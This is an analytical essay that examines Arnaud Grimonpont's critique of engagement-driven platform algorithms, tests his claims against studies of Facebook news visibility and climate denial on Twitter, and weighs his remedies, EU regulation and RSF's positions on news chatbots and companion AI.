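Independent data show that the change in news on Facebook that Grimonpont calls censorship was a steep fall, not the quadrupling printed in the English version of his interview. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations and found that reactions fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024. Dividing by four gives a fall of 75%, so "quadrupled" is probably a mistranslation of "divided by four".

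Reactions are only a stand-in for how many people saw a post, but the researchers rule out several other explanations for the fall. The news organisations did not post less, visits to a subset of their websites stayed fairly stable, and reactions on other social media did not fall in the same way. On Facebook, reactions to 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of Netflix and the National Football League, rose by 78%. The fall also followed an announced policy, the 2021 update, which *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) describes as explicitly reducing the visibility of political and civic news.

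Grimonpont is right about the fall, but his starting date of 2018 is too early, since that year's changes had a much smaller effect. "Censorship" is too strong a word for most of it, because news organisations in the United States could still publish and readers could still visit their pages. Canada's case is closer to censorship, because Meta has blocked news there since 2023.

The episode fits badly with the idea of a selection of the worst. Low-quality outlets drew about three times as many reactions per post as high-quality ones, yet they lost the most visibility under Meta's policy and gained the most when Meta reversed it in January 2025. The company had spent years holding back some of its most engaging news, and people reacted to sport and entertainment instead. What Grimonpont calls censorship therefore did part of what he wants platforms to do. The episode supports his complaint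 about power better than his complaint about engagement, because one company could remove most of the audience for news and later restore some of it, without a vote either time.

### Climate as a test

Grimonpont uses climate change as an example of a problem that societies can't solve without shared facts. For *From hashtags to hostility* (2025), the French team of Chavalarias, Bouchaud and colleagues collected more than 400 million tweets about climate change, in English and French, from 2015 until Twitter closed its data access in spring 2023. They grouped accounts into communities by who reposted whom, then compared the communities that accept human-caused climate change with those that deny it.

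Deniers made up 25% to 30% of these accounts until spring 2022, and half by December. In a survey of 30 countries that year, 37% of people did not accept that humans are causing climate change, including those with no opinion. Deniers thus had a much larger presence on Twitter than among the public.

Chavalarias and colleagues attribute part of the increase to the ranking. In an earlier audit, members of the team found that Twitter's feeds contained 32% more toxic tweets than they would have without amplification, and that the excess rose to almost 49% after Musk took over in October 2022. Deniers posted 2.75 times as many toxic tweets as the other side. From this, the researchers infer that the new ranking must have shown people more denial and less climate science. The inference is reasonable, but they did not measure how often either kind of post appeared in people's feeds.

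In the same weeks, Musk also let banned accounts return, and climate scientists reported more abuse. A third of pro-climate activists stopped tweeting immediately after the takeover, and the number of pro-climate tweets halved, which gave deniers a larger share of the conversation. The deniers' rise had also begun in July, three months before Musk arrived. To isolate the ranking's effect, researchers would have to compare climate posts in the same users' ranked and chronological feeds, as others have done for anger and partisanship.

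The study also gives organised deception a larger role than Grimonpont does. On 20 and 21 July 2022, some 43,000 accounts suddenly spread a story that CNN planned to use climate change to frighten people once fear of Covid had faded. More than 1,800 of the accounts were created in a single week in April. From the share of accounts that Twitter later suspended, the researchers roughly estimate that half of all the accounts involved were fake. Grimonpont thinks most people who spread misinformation believe it. That could be true of the people who repeated the CNN story even if those who launched it did not believe it.

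The researchers also don't establish that Twitter changed public opinion. In the survey they cite, belief in human-caused climate change fell from 69% in 2019 to 63% in 2022. Musk didn't buy Twitter until late October 2022, so his changes to the ranking can explain very little of the fall.

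## His remedies, his later warnings about chatbots, and the book's reception

Grimonpont's answer to these harms is to let citizens decide how platforms rank information. In the description of the paperback, the publisher urges people to stop being slaves of the algorithms and become their masters, and calls an information democracy a vital necessity. In its summary of the first edition, Actes Sud adds that such a democracy would help build a collective intelligence. Neither text names a law or an institution that would bring it about. The specific measures discussed here come from an interview Grimonpont gave to Ara in June 2025, two and a half years after the book came out, while he was working for RSF. Some may therefore be newer than the book.

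### Why he wants rules as well as lessons

Ara's interviewer asked whether media literacy could do for social media what awareness campaigns do for fast food. Grimonpont replied that those campaigns don't work at all, since anyone driving around a city still sees hundreds of fast-food advertisements. He also doubts that everyone can act as a part-time journalist every day, separating good information from bad.

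The advertisements are poor evidence because they show only that restaurants still spend money on persuasion. Testing whether the campaigns work would require comparing people who had seen them with people who had not. His doubt about part-time journalists is more convincing. Even an excellent reader can judge only the posts that appear in the feed, and training will not reveal a study that the software left out.

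The French philosopher Anne Alombert, a member of France's digital council, the Conseil national du numérique, starts from a similar position in *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives* (2024). She objects to plans to ban smartphones in some public places or ration people's data before the state has tried to limit the power of platforms. But she sees more use for education than Grimonpont does. She suggests that schools encourage young people to join groups that rate content for others, where they would learn to judge information while changing what other people see.

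### Deciding what counts as quality

The first rule Grimonpont proposes would force platforms to amplify quality content. On a platform like X, engineers could do this by adding a bonus to the scores of high-quality posts. In the earlier example with Twitter's 2023 weights, the provocation beat the vaccine explainer by about 0.43 points. A bonus of 0.44 would put the explainer ahead, and that is less than the 0.5 points a post would get from a like that was certain to happen. The hard part is political, because somebody has to set the size of the bonus and decide which posts receive it, and a government with that power could favor its allies.

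Grimonpont admits that quality is hard to define, but says that today's feeds are so far from it that designing something better would be easy. Simply switching off the ranking would not achieve this, since the chronological feeds in the Meta experiment showed people more untrustworthy content.

Grimonpont suggested that citizens could vote on what counts as quality content, which the interviewer found frightening in some places. He based the idea on his view that people recognise poor content, just as nobody thinks fast food is healthy. He did not explain whether they would vote on individual posts, publishers or general criteria. The choice matters because people who all want accurate news can still disagree about which newspaper is accurate. When Milli's team re-sorted feeds, readers already lost posts from their political opponents, and a national vote could let a majority push a minority's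 posts out of everyone's feed.

Alombert describes a system that already works without clicks. The association Tournesol asks people who have watched a video to rate it on criteria such as clarity, reliability and the importance of its subject, and its algorithm uses those ratings to recommend videos. It can therefore recommend a video that few people have seen, which could have helped Grimonpont's food study. But people who choose to rate videos may have different tastes from everyone else, so their ratings are a weak substitute for a vote by all citizens.

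Grimonpont's other way to define quality is to judge how an organisation produces news. He says reviewing every item would be impossible and probably undesirable. A regulator could instead ask whether journalists follow a code of ethics, cross-check their information and protect their sources, practices that have broad support in the profession. RSF's *AI and the Right to Information* (2024) similarly proposes that search engines, large platforms and chatbots give more visibility to sources that meet standards such as the Journalism Trust Initiative, a certification scheme that RSF itself launched.

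Under such a rule, a newspaper could publish an unpopular opinion without losing its place in the ranking. But careful newsrooms sometimes publish false stories, and people without a newsroom are sometimes right. RSF itself cites as a harm that Dylan Page, a young British news influencer, regularly gets more views on TikTok than the BBC or *The New York Times*. The size of Page's audience is not evidence of how Page checks facts, which a test of process is supposed to examine. The rule also wouldn't have helped the food study unless its standards covered research as well as journalism.

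### Identity checks and six billion fake accounts

Grimonpont told Ara that only strict identity verification can solve the problem of fake accounts. He argues that almost nobody minds showing their face in a public square, and that the same should be true online. He says Facebook deletes six billion fake accounts each year, and infers from this that it has more fake accounts than real ones.

He gives no source for the six billion, and his conclusion would not follow even if the number were right. Deletions add up over a whole year, while the number of fakes on the platform at any moment depends on how long each one survives. If new fakes appear about as fast as Facebook deletes them, then:

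fakes present at any moment = fakes deleted per year × average lifetime in years

If a fake account lasts one day on average, six billion deletions a year mean about 16 million fakes at any moment. To equal Facebook's roughly three billion regular users, the fakes would have to last six months on average. This calculation leaves out any fakes that Facebook never catches, and their number can't be estimated from its deletions.

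Identity checks would help against organised deception, such as the campaign that spread the CNN story in 2022. They would do less about what Grimonpont sees as the larger problem, since people who sincerely believe in a flat Earth would pass the check and keep posting. His proposal to let citizens vote on quality is a better reason for verification, since an online vote means little if one person can vote many times.

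The comparison with a square also supports a milder measure than the one he proposes. Passers-by can see a stranger's face without learning their name. Likewise, a platform could check that each account belongs to a real person but let that person post under a pseudonym. Somebody would still hold the records linking pseudonyms to names, and a government looking for a dissident or a journalist's source could demand them. Grimonpont counts protecting sources among the marks of good journalism, so by his own standards he has reason to worry about those records.

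### A public network, or new algorithms on the old ones

Grimonpont had called for a public social network, but Ara's interviewer doubted it would work, because Bluesky is less toxic than X but has not matched it. Grimonpont agreed that a technical solution is not enough. He said that hundreds of alternative platforms exist but lose the race for attention because they were not designed to win it. He would therefore change the rules for every platform first, so that the alternatives could compete on equal terms.

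Equal rules would not bring people's friends to the new network, though, so the trap that keeps students on TikTok could remain. Public ownership might not end the contest for attention either. Alombert praises public broadcasters for protecting a variety of views and programmes, but concedes that audience size is now a decisive criterion for them too.

Grimonpont proposes *dégroupage* ("unbundling") rather than state ownership of social networks, an idea that other researchers and campaigners also support. At present a company such as TikTok stores people's posts and also recommends and moderates them. The law would require it to let outside organisations offer some of these services on its platform, and each user would choose among them. A university, a newspaper, a political party or a group of jazz musicians could run its own recommendation algorithm and publish its criteria. Users could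 pick one algorithm or alternate between several, as readers can with the newspapers *Le Figaro* and *L'Humanité*. They would keep their friends and followers because they would stay on the same platform.

Alombert cites the French telephone network as a precedent. France Télécom had to let competitors use its copper lines, though only after a fight. She accepts that platforms might deserve payment in return, and wants an independent authority to set the terms, subject to review by a judge. She also argues that if platforms are not publishers, as they maintain, they should not be allowed to impose an editorial line through their algorithms.

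She acknowledges that the new services could be as toxic as the old ones, but thinks governments could greatly reduce this risk by penalising exploitative business models and supporting recommendation systems that serve the public interest. Another difficulty is that people may never choose a service, much as most of the X users in the experiment by Gauthier's team were on the default feed.

Unbundling would give users more informational autonomy, as a menu would give the customer in Grimonpont's restaurant more choice. But it might not give them the shared facts he also wants, because they could choose feeds with no news in common. A duty to amplify reliable news could show everyone some of the same facts, but only by overriding the choices of people who would rather see something else. Grimonpont did not tell Ara which should take priority when autonomy and shared facts conflict.

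### What European law already requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act already regulates recommendation algorithms. As RSF summarises it, very large platforms must:

- disclose the criteria their recommendation systems use and any options for changing them
- offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user
- assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their services create
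- undergo regular external audits
- give approved researchers access to data

The second duty gives users one alternative to the default recommendation algorithm. RSF warns that very few people choose the alternative when the default maximises engagement, particularly if the option is buried in the settings. A larger share of the X users in that experiment chose it, but they were still a minority.

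None of these duties explicitly requires platforms to favour quality news, hold votes or admit rival algorithms. The duty to reduce systemic risks might lead to some of the same results, because regulators could press a company to change its weights if they concluded that engagement ranking was damaging public debate. Alombert complains that European rules still rest on the assumption that each platform controls its own network from the centre.

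The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading blue ticks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking data. The fine did not concern the kinds of posts X's ranking promotes.

Ara's interviewer asked why politicians would regulate social media when echo chambers help them. Grimonpont accepted that this is one reason they have done so little. He replied that politicians have sometimes acted bravely against their own short-term interests, though he gave no example, and that people agree social media is toxic.

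### From feeds to chatbots

Grimonpont does not blame news organisations for relying on social networks, because they were short of money and needed the audience. He now sees the same thing happening with AI chatbots. He told Ara that major outlets are making deals with internet giants "without any guarantee of integrity or pluralism".

RSF's 2024 recommendations explain what those guarantees might protect. On pluralism, RSF worries that an AI company that chooses whose articles to license also decides which outlets its chatbot draws on. It mentions OpenAI's agreements with Axel Springer and *Le Monde*, and fears that such deals will shrink the audience of smaller outlets. On integrity, it reports that Microsoft's Copilot made mistakes in 30% of its answers to factual questions about the 2023 Swiss and German elections, and often attributed the mistakes to news organisations. That figure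 describes a 2023 chatbot, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate of current ones. Even a chatbot that made no errors could leave out most newspapers, so the worry about licensing would remain.

This extends Grimonpont's complaint about private power more than the one about engagement. A company funded by subscriptions can make a newspaper invisible just by not signing a contract with it.

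The recommendations do not name Grimonpont, so they count as RSF's positions, although he worked there. They also contain his claim about two and a half hours a day on social media and link to DataReportal's July 2023 statistics, which are probably his source. RSF wants the law to treat AI systems that distribute news as high-risk, which the EU's AI Act does not do. It proposes criminal penalties for people who intentionally publish harmful deepfakes, and wants media organisations to have the right to refuse the use of their work in AI systems or be paid for it. It also wants public money for a language model grounded in European journalism. Its most ambitious demand is that 10% of AI companies' annual budgets should fund international governance and oversight. The levy would apply to budgets rather than profits, so companies that lose money would also have to pay it.

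RSF then took part in talks on a code of practice to help companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but left on 2 April 2025. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* reported its reasons as the industry's overwhelming influence and the absence of safeguards for the right to information. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) reported that RSF's director general, Thibaut Bruttin, complained that the code had no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information. A week earlier, lawmakers who had negotiated the Act had complained to the Commission that the latest draft made it voluntary for companies to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

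The Commission published the final code on 10 July, and signing it is voluntary for companies, according to WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Digital Watch's *RSF urges countries adopting CoE's AI Framework to avoid self-regulation* reports that RSF also urged countries adopting the Council of Europe's convention on AI to pass binding national laws rather than rely on voluntary rules.

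Grimonpont also warns that people can become emotionally dependent on chatbots. He told Ara about a teenager who took his own life after becoming attached to a Character.AI character modelled on Daenerys from *Game of Thrones*. The boy had withdrawn from his friends, and in one conversation the character invited him to join her in her world. Grimonpont says the boy died because he had fallen in love with the character, but these facts alone do not establish that cause.

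Grimonpont says the service has about 20 million users who spend an hour and a half a day talking to its characters. That would be 30 million hours a day, about a four-hundredth of the time he says people spend on social media. He expects the attraction to grow once people can talk to lifelike characters by video. He also says that 200,000 people signed a petition when a new owner banned sexual conversations, because they felt they had lost their lovers.

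If he is right about the petition, his argument about social media does not easily apply to companion chatbots. Unlike the students trapped on TikTok, people who use these chatbots can leave without losing touch with friends, and those who signed the petition wanted fewer restrictions. A case for regulating the chatbots would have to rest on the harm they do or on users' inability to stop. Grimonpont did not propose a remedy for this dependence in the interview, and none of his measures for social media would address it.

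### How readers received the book

The most easily traced responses to *Algocratie* are Catalan. Grimonpont gave the Ara interview while visiting Barcelona at the invitation of the Catalan Communication Society. The interviewer never assesses the book itself but uses several questions to challenge his proposals, including the vote on quality and the public network.

Two months earlier, the Catalan essayist Ingrid Guardiola had included the translation in a list of recommendations for Interacció, a cultural website run by Barcelona's provincial council. She was reading it alongside recent books by Ekaitz Cancela and Daniel Innerarity to understand today's platform capitalism and "algorithmocracy", but she did not say what she thought of it. She also admitted that hard work had left her with less attention for books, and that she tended to look in them for what she already wanted to find.

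When the Reuters Institute announced Grimonpont's seminar on RSF's AI charter in 2023, it described *Algocratie* in one line, in English, as a book about the impact of algorithms on democracies around the world, but did not evaluate it.

General web searches turn up no French reviews of the book or French interviews about it. This is weak evidence that none exist, because many newspaper reviews are behind paywalls and radio programmes often leave little searchable text.
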